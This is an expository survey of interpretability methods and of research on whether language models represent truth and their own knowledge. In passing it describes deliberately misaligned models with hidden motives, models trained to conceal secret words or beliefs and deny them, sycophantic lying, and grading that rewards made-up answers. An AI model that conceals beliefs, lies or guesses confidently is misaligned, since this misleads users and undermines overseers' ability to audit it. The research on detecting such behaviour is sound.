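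One way to test whether a model uses a property is to erase that property from its activations and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, then removed the directions the probe used from the activations. They trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until no linear probe did better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

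| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted before | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can clearly decode the start of a phrase from BERT, since always choosing the most common label would score only 59%, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions at all. Erasing the part of speech hurt them a lot, while erasing random directions hurt them little, so BERT evidently uses the part of speech. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy did not indicate how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

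Erasure can mislead when it removes more than the property being tested. Erasing the grammatical relation removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions was nearly as destructive. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct relation back to the model and retrained its output stage, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had also removed other useful information.

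The result for phrases has limits too. BERT could see the words it was predicting, which explains the 94% accuracy. When the researchers hid the words, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.5%, so the model may use this information slightly. These figures come from erasing the information in the final activations, and earlier layers may already have used it.

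This kind of erasure removes only the information that a linear probe can detect. In the four-landmark example, erasing the direction (0.6, 0.8) leaves one number for each landmark: 3.4 for the Eiffel Tower, −3.0 for the Louvre, −4.2 for the Space Needle and 2.2 for the Tokyo Tower. No single threshold separates the Paris landmarks from the others, but a probe with several thresholds could separate them, for the same reason that a non-linear probe can solve the XOR example.

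### Patching one run into another

Patching replaces information instead of removing it. Researchers run a model on one prompt, save an activation, and copy it into the same place while the model processes another prompt. (Causal tracing is a version in which researchers corrupt the second prompt with noise.) Suppose the second prompt asks which city the Space Needle is in. If copying in an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer from "Seattle" to "Paris", that activation must carry information that can determine the answer. It also carries everything else the model represents at that point, so the two prompts should differ only in the property under study.

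Researchers can also swap one component for another. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they suppressed a component associated with Texas and put in one associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The components came from a second network trained to imitate the model, but the original model produced the answer, so a wrong interpretation of the components would probably have failed the test.

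An activation can matter even if patching it has no effect, because the model may have a backup. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score of "Paris", and a later head adds 3 only if the score is still below 2. Removing either head's output leaves the score at 3, so testing one head at a time would suggest that neither matters. Removing both lowers the score to 0. Erasing a property in the middle of a model has the same problem, because later layers can recover the property from other positions.

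A patch that has an effect can still mislead if the activation is unnatural. Among the four landmarks, adding a direction to the Space Needle's activation moved it to (−0.6, 6.2), and none of the original activations has a second entry that high. The later layers might respond to such a vector through a mechanism that ordinary prompts never trigger. Using activations from real prompts reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since the patched position may represent the Eiffel Tower while its neighbours still represent the Space Needle. Comparing the effect with that of patches from unrelated prompts helps, as does checking that the model still handles the rest of the text normally.

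### Sparse autoencoders

Probes, erasure and most patching experiments require a researcher to choose a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being told what they should mean. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a few entries of a long list of directions d₁, …, dₙ:

x̂ = f₁ · d₁ + f₂ · d₂ + … + fₙ · dₙ.

The list usually has many more directions than the activation has entries. In the classic version, training minimises

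‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ),

where no f can be negative. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the f values to 0. The hope is that each remaining direction stands for one thing, such as "peak" or "symmetry" in the activation for the Matterhorn.

This formula doesn't require the directions to be meaningful. People or language models name each direction afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. They can test a name by using it to predict where else the direction will be active, but Šekrst and Geld note that a name may pass this test even if it describes something merely correlated with the right property.

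If the directions found by a sparse autoencoder match the concepts a model uses, they should help a probe, especially one with little training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly with the model Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary probes, then measured its AUROC on new examples. They then repeated this after adding probes trained on autoencoder directions to the candidates.

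With plenty of data, the procedure selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Performance didn't improve on average with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons, ordinary probes did at least as well when some labels were wrong, and usually did better when the test texts differed from the training texts, such as by being in another language. The autoencoders helped reveal errors and misleading patterns in the datasets, but simpler methods could find the same problems.

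These results are good evidence against using these autoencoders to build classifiers when labels are available, but weaker evidence against using autoencoders for their main purpose, which is to discover properties nobody has thought to label.

### Models that describe activations

A newer approach trains a language model to read another model's activations and describe them in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of the models they wanted to study. The prompt for such an oracle contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the target model to the vector h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

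h_new = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

Researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and predict the words near an activation.

In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, researchers trained models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from prompts that contained only a name. The oracle got about 14% of the facts right for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The trained models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these facts, so the oracles missed most of the facts the models could produce. The oracles had no training in expressing uncertainty and often answered with little evidence.

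An oracle may also guess a correct answer from the surrounding text. Much of its training consists of predicting nearby words, so it may reconstruct the prompt and then answer as any language model would. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) uses a baseline in which one model reconstructs the text from the activation and another answers from that text alone. If the baseline does as well as the oracle, the oracle's answers need not contain anything about the target model beyond its input.

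Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested oracles on identical words taken from situations where the model had all the information it needed to solve a problem and from situations where some was missing. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. In a test with topics that Chinese models censor, oracles sometimes revealed more when given no activations, so their answers evidently drew on their own knowledge.

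Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, point out that such tests can underestimate an oracle. Many oracles answer "No" to nearly everything, but the probability they assign to "Yes" still varies with the activation. On one flattery-detection task, an oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUROC of 0.83. The 53 identical classifications may therefore hide some sensitivity to the model's state.

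Bauer and colleagues also filtered out guesses by asking an oracle each question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the responses agreed. On a secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% for single answers to 94.3%, but left only 19.4% of the questions with an answer. Their improved training made oracles more specific, but oracles given extra training on particular tasks never beat simple linear probes.

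Oracles need training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two models together without such questions. One model turns an activation h into a short text, and the other turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two activations, ‖h − ĥ‖². The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

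Researchers can also change a model's output by editing the text description of its activation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description mentioned rabbits. The researchers rewrote it to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test in which auditors found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model 12% to 15% of the time with this tool, compared with less than 3% without it.

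A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post, began training one system on deliberately false descriptions written by Claude. The resulting system recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal system, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the input text correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

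*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how well the descriptions separate true claims from false ones, using the system's second model as the judge. The judge ranked a description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked a description above a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing given the standard error of 6.7 points.

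False claims about the prompt are easy to catch, so *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a method that first produces a text people can check, then answers questions from it. Claims about what a model believes are much harder to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned a suspicion of being tested more often in tests than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that represents only artificial wording would produce the same pattern. For now, these descriptions are most useful for suggesting hypotheses to test in other ways.

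| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with controls | An outside reader can easily recover the property | Whether the model uses it | This probe did not find it here, but a non-linear one might |
| Erasure | The output depends on what the researchers removed | Whether they also removed something else | No sign of use at this point, though the model may have used the property earlier or have a backup |
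| Patching | The activation carries information that can change the output | Which property matters, and whether ordinary prompts work the same way | This activation alone has little effect, perhaps because of a backup |
| Sparse autoencoder | A pattern recurs across many activations | Whether its name is right and whether the model uses it | The property has no direction of its own in this autoencoder, but a probe may still find it |
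| Activation-describing model | A hypothesis, and evidence of decodable information if it beats readers of the text alone | Whether a given claim is a guess | Very little, since these models miss much of what the target can say |

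## Do models represent what is true and what they know?

A probe for truth would be most useful for statements that researchers can't check themselves, unlike the colour of a disc or whether a word is a noun. If a model's activations separated true statements from false ones in general, researchers could use them to find out which answer to an open question the model represents as true, or to notice when its output contradicts that representation. But training a probe usually requires labels, and people can only label statements they already know to be true or false.

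### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
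2. Run both through the model and save an activation for each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

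[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is needed because a probe could make the first term 0 by always outputting 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The method answers the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first row this gives (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8, so the answer is "Yes". The loss stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ are swapped, so it can't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate, so the method can't score below 50%.

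Across five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. One test put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models' answers, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA didn't fall (82.1% before, 83.8% after). Its accuracy was lower, at 61.7%, on GPT-J, the only one of the models built like today's chatbots.

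Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tried the method on LLaMA 30B, using simple sentences paired with their negations. The probes reached a very low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the average probability was 0.968 for sentences without "not" and 0.035 for sentences with it. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which the subtraction in step 3 should have hidden.

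Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this problem comes from the loss itself. Let h be any property that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as having an even number of letters. If a probe gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the first term is [h − h]² = 0, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. So a probe for even numbers of letters gets a loss of 0, just as a probe for truth would.

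The proof doesn't show whether training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy at telling whether a review was positive fell to 50%, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Looking for the direction in which the pairs vary most, without requiring consistency, gave similar results, so the consistency requirement seems to contribute little.

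*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the distractions by normalising groups of similar activations separately. It notes that step 3 removes only the most prominent difference, and that the next most prominent may not be knowledge either. Normalising by group should help against random words, but a character's view of what is true is much harder to exclude because it has much the same logical structure as the truth.

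### Directions for truth

The results are better with labels. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple true and false statements about which cities are in which countries, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger. They ran the statements through three sizes of Llama 2 and subtracted the average activation of the false ones from that of the true ones to get a candidate direction for truth.

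In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on the meanings of Spanish words. The two kinds of statement seem to have little in common apart from being true or false. Negated statements are more probable text when they are false, which is evidence against the explanation that the probes simply detect probable text. For example, the largest model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance at telling true from false on some datasets of negated statements.

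Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use the direction. They learned it from statements about cities and their negations, then added it to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and asked the model to label them as true or false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements exactly like true ones, the direction scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. A direction from an ordinary trained probe scored only 0.33, although it classified statements about as accurately. But the direction for probable text, learned without any labels for truth, scored 0.70. For the Spanish statements without "not", truth and probability almost coincide, so part of the effect may have nothing to do with truth.

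Negation also reduces the accuracy of probes trained with labels. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a well-known set of non-linear truth probes, which were right about 82% of the time on scientific facts. On negated versions of such facts, they were right only 37% to 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to between 53% and 60%.

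A small example shows how a probe can do worse than chance. Suppose that along one direction every true statement has the value 1 and every false one −1. Along a second direction the values are 2 and −2, but "not" reverses them. The second direction might represent whether the things mentioned belong together, as Paris and France do. A probe trained only on statements without "not" can't tell the two directions apart and may add them up:

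| Statement | First direction | Second direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 2 | 1 |

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained why probes for truth can fail on negated statements. It identified two directions in a model's activations. The first separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, while the second reverses under negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can mix the two and misclassify negated ones, but training on both kinds would isolate the first direction. The paper's classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate at detecting more complex lies.

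In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that the balance between the two directions changes across a model's layers. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on statements without "not" ranked nearly all the negated statements the wrong way round. By the middle layers, the direction that ignores "not" dominated, and the probes worked on both kinds of statement. But Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of an older model, so the effect in early layers can't fully explain what they found.

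Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple statements can do poorly on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities, which require no real counting, had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about whether these statements were true, but in a different form. Results were similar for arithmetic with several steps. The researchers didn't check whether the models could judge such statements when asked, so some of the failures may show only that the models hadn't worked out the answer.

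### When a model says what it represents as false

A truth probe that works on written statements may not work on a model's own false answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds, including facts, logic, ethics and the plots of novels. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. Ying and colleagues call this sycophantic lying, although a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in the subject may not be lying.

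A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together worked on every kind, including the sycophantic answers. A general direction therefore exists, even though training on one kind of statement doesn't reliably find it. Ying and colleagues conclude that there are both general and specialised directions. In a smaller model, adding most of the specialised directions made correct answers slightly more likely compared with wrong ones, while adding the general direction made them slightly less likely. The model may therefore not use the general direction, even though a probe can decode it.

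*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the same character gave both the correct and the incorrect answers. This is the same problem that Farquhar and colleagues found with Alice, but in probes trained with labels.

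To test whether a lie detector works, we need to know what the model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might have only learned to produce the sentence. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) therefore trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs were visible in their written reasoning. One model assumed that every user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied having any information about the user's gender.

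On models that had only been told to lie, detectors based on activations or output probabilities were typically 81% to 85% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. On the trained models, their accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. A language model that read the reasoning scored 82%, partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that appeared in the reasoning. When models were told to lie, all the detectors did better on the more capable ones, so capability isn't the obstacle. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other tools.

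### Are these beliefs?

Herrmann and Levinstein, the philosophers who tested the probes on negations, give four conditions for a belief-like state, which can be used to judge truth directions.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. Truth directions meet this condition for simple facts. The condition is weak because, among statements that people can label with confidence, the true ones are also the ones that are commonly believed and easy to verify online. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data can't separate these properties.

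Coherence requires the representation to treat related statements consistently, including negations, combinations and rewordings. Truth directions in the middle and later layers do fairly well on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and". *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the probabilities it measured in models rarely obeyed the laws of probability exactly, but small adjustments were usually enough to fix this. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either. However, coherence can't distinguish truth from other properties, since the probabilities that a statement is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1.

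Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the representation works across subjects. The evidence for this is mixed. One direction can cover facts, logic and fiction, but directions for single facts fail on counting. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement made the direction almost perpendicular to the one without the question.

A model uses a representation only if it relies on it the way a person relies on a belief. If researchers reversed a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model should stop recommending an umbrella in the rain. Marks and Tegmark's intervention had the much narrower effect of changing which statements a model labelled as true. The general direction that Ying and colleagues found didn't even improve answers to factual questions.

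By these standards, larger models have something like beliefs about simple facts, but nobody has found a single place where a model records everything it treats as true.

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's behaviour, as economists do with people. Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to a patient having kidney disease. It should order a test if told to test whenever the probability is above 33%, or if told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. It should also accept a bet that wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one otherwise, since the expected gain is 0.4 · 2 − 0.6 · 1 = 0.2 points. If all its answers follow from one number, that number works like a degree of belief.

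Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 such questions about each of 500 patients, 500 positions in the party game Werewolf and 500 social science experiments. They estimated one number z per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For yes-or-no decisions, the formula was

log-odds of "yes" = α + β · log-odds of z,

with α and β fixed for each question. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable, and often needed a higher probability to act when the same decision was worded as a bet.

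This is good evidence of coherence and of a kind of use, which Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone could provide. But it doesn't show where in the activations the number is, and answers can be consistent but wrong. The parameters alone also don't determine the number. When two models reasoned about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which reasoning they had written.

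### Knowing whether it knows

A model may also represent how likely it is to be right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, measured this in two ways. The researchers asked the model to propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true. They also trained the model to predict, before proposing an answer, whether it knew the answer.

The main test is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it assigns a 70% probability are correct. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format, and they judged an answer more accurately after seeing several of their own attempts. Their predictions of whether they would answer correctly partly carried over to new kinds of task, but were less well calibrated there. Calibration alone isn't enough, because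 a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a possible internal basis for such judgements. They used sparse autoencoders to identify directions in a model's activations that separate subjects it can recall facts about, such as particular athletes or films, from those it can't. Changing activations along these directions changed whether a chat model declined to answer. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, so post-training apparently reused a signal that was already there. Changing activations along these directions also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt, the last step in recalling a fact.

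In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude Haiku 3.5. Components that favour declining to answer are active by default, and components that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines when asked the same about "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the components for familiar names, it answered that Batkin plays chess.

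The same thing can happen without any intervention when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and the model then produced a plausible answer. A signal that a name is familiar only roughly indicates whether the model can answer the question.

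A model's statements about its knowledge can also differ from what it can recall. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when asked whether it knew the answer. In another case, the model said it didn't know when asked a question directly, then invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. Further training made the two responses agree in both cases.

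### Why models guess

A model may have little incentive to express uncertainty, even when it can detect it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, argues that pretraining would lead models to give false answers even if every training text were correct. One of its test questions asks for Kalai's birthday. No general pattern determines a person's birthday, so a model that hasn't memorised the date can only guess.

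Post-training could teach models to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading them discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p,

which is always at least as good as the 0 points for admitting ignorance. Even a random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point.

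Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and would guess right a quarter of the time on the rest. If one guesses when it doesn't know and the other admits ignorance, the first gets 70 points but gives 30 false answers, while the second gets 60 points and gives none. A developer who picks the model with the higher score would therefore pick the one that makes up answers.

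The proposed remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The guessing model would get 70 − 30 · 3 = −20 points, and the other model would still get 60.

The arithmetic shows that the usual grading rewards guessing, but not how many of current models' false answers result from it. Changing the grading can't help a model that misjudges p, as Claude Haiku 3.5 apparently did with Karpathy's paper. Smolin and Wilder found encouraging evidence that models can apply a stated threshold. They told models to act only above probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20% or 33%. Small models often acted at quite different levels of confidence, but GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined in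 detail, came close to the stated ones.

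## How much does a model know that it does not say?

When a model gives a wrong answer, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and failed to retrieve it. Benchmarks score both cases the same way, but a missing fact calls for more training data or a larger model, while a stored fact may only need a better way to retrieve it.

### Ranking answers instead of writing them

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by how well one can use a model to rank possible answers. For each question, they collect many plausible answers, score each one, and look at every pair that consists of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's knowledge of the fact is

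K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs).

If K is 1, every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. K is almost the same as AUROC, but Gekhman and colleagues calculate it separately for each question. A score that only separated easy questions from hard ones could have a high AUROC across a whole dataset without helping to rank the answers to any one question.

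An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. The researchers tried the probability that the model writes the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. An internal score may also use activations. The researchers' internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations for the question and answer together. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external one.

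For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called B58. The table leaves out the length-adjusted score, which did worst.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
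| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones makes eight pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" ranks above every incorrect answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks last, so only three pairs are right. When the model checks the answers, "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count as right. The probe gets all eight pairs right, although "Volvo" scores only slightly above "BMW Group".

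The probe gives even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 50%, so if it were used to classify answers one at a time, it would label all six as wrong. A K of 1 means only that the answers are ranked correctly, and the model may still have nothing that amounts to confidence in the answer.

### Answers that a thousand attempts miss

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They chose these subjects because each question has only one answer, which is hard to guess. For every question, they sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to grade them, and added the dataset's answer if it was not among them.

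The probe gave a higher average K than any external score for every combination of model and subject. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best external score's (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The gap was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. The best external score always came from asking the model to check the answer, so the models were already better at judging answers than at writing them.

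For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one although the model had never written it. This fell to 7.2% when the test also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. Luck can't explain much of this. The counts for the questions about spouses imply more than 200 different wrong answers per question, so a random ranking would rarely put the correct answer first.

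These cases limit how much sampling more answers and choosing the best can improve accuracy. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. With the same probe, accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

### What the probe contributes

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe, but not the external scores, on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. Each question came with the correct answer and an incorrect one, which they sampled from the same model with more randomness. Some of the gap might therefore come from the probe's training instead of from the model.

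The probe is very unlikely to have learned the facts itself, because the researchers removed test questions from its training data and a linear probe has only a few thousand parameters. The link between the B58 and Volvo Buses must therefore come from the model.

But training labels can teach a probe useful patterns other than facts. Every correct answer in its training data matched the dataset's wording exactly, and so did the answers that the researchers added later. A probe that had learned to score this wording higher would favour those added answers without any knowledge of buses. It could also learn that some record labels are the right answer more often than others. A pattern like that would help little on questions about spouses, where almost every answer is a different person, yet the gap appeared there too. A good control would be a probe trained on the answers without the questions.

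Another possible shortcut was for the probe to detect the model's preferred answers, since these were also the correct answers in the training data. That would have worked against the result, because such a probe would rank an answer near the bottom if the model never writes it.

The size of the gap also depends on which scores the researchers compared. If they had trained the model to check answers using the same 2,000 questions, the external score might have matched the internal one. A more powerful probe might have found more knowledge. Because the 40% figure compares one probe of the activations with three ways of scoring the output, it is good evidence that hidden knowledge exists but a poor estimate of how much there is.

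The probe also always receives the answer it scores. When the model processes the words "Volvo Buses", its layers may retrieve facts about that company, including which buses it makes, that the question alone would not trigger. Similarly, a person may recognise a name they couldn't recall. The result shows that the parameters connect the bus with its maker, but not that they enable the model to retrieve the maker from the question alone.

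### Encoded but not recalled

Reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used only models' answers in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote questions about each. One fact was that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money. They asked 13 models each question eight times and collected more than four million responses.

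For each question q, g(q) is the share of correct responses among those that were clearly correct or incorrect. The definitions are:

- **Encoded:** g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of two tasks that include the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. The model either continues the passage or answers a question about it.
- **Known:** g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without the passage. Two wordings ask for the bassist (the direct questions) and two ask for the band (the reverse questions).

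The models had to do the encoding tasks without reasoning, so that they couldn't work out an answer they had not stored. They answered the other questions both with and without it. This gives five profiles, here as percentages of all facts:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
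| Recall with reasoning | yes | only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. In the Gemma family, the larger model had far fewer encoding failures than the smallest but more recall failures. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for the best models is now recalling facts rather than storing them.

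Most of the answers can't be obvious from the passages, because Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts with the same passages. Larger models are also better at guessing, though, so they may have guessed some answers from the text. The high encoding rates persisted when the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, so a lenient threshold doesn't explain them.

The bigger problem is that a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, but counts as known only if it succeeds at all four others. Suppose a model gets each kind of question right for 90% of the facts, with or without the passage, and its mistakes fall at random. It would then encode

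1 − 0.1² = 99%

of the facts but know only

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%.

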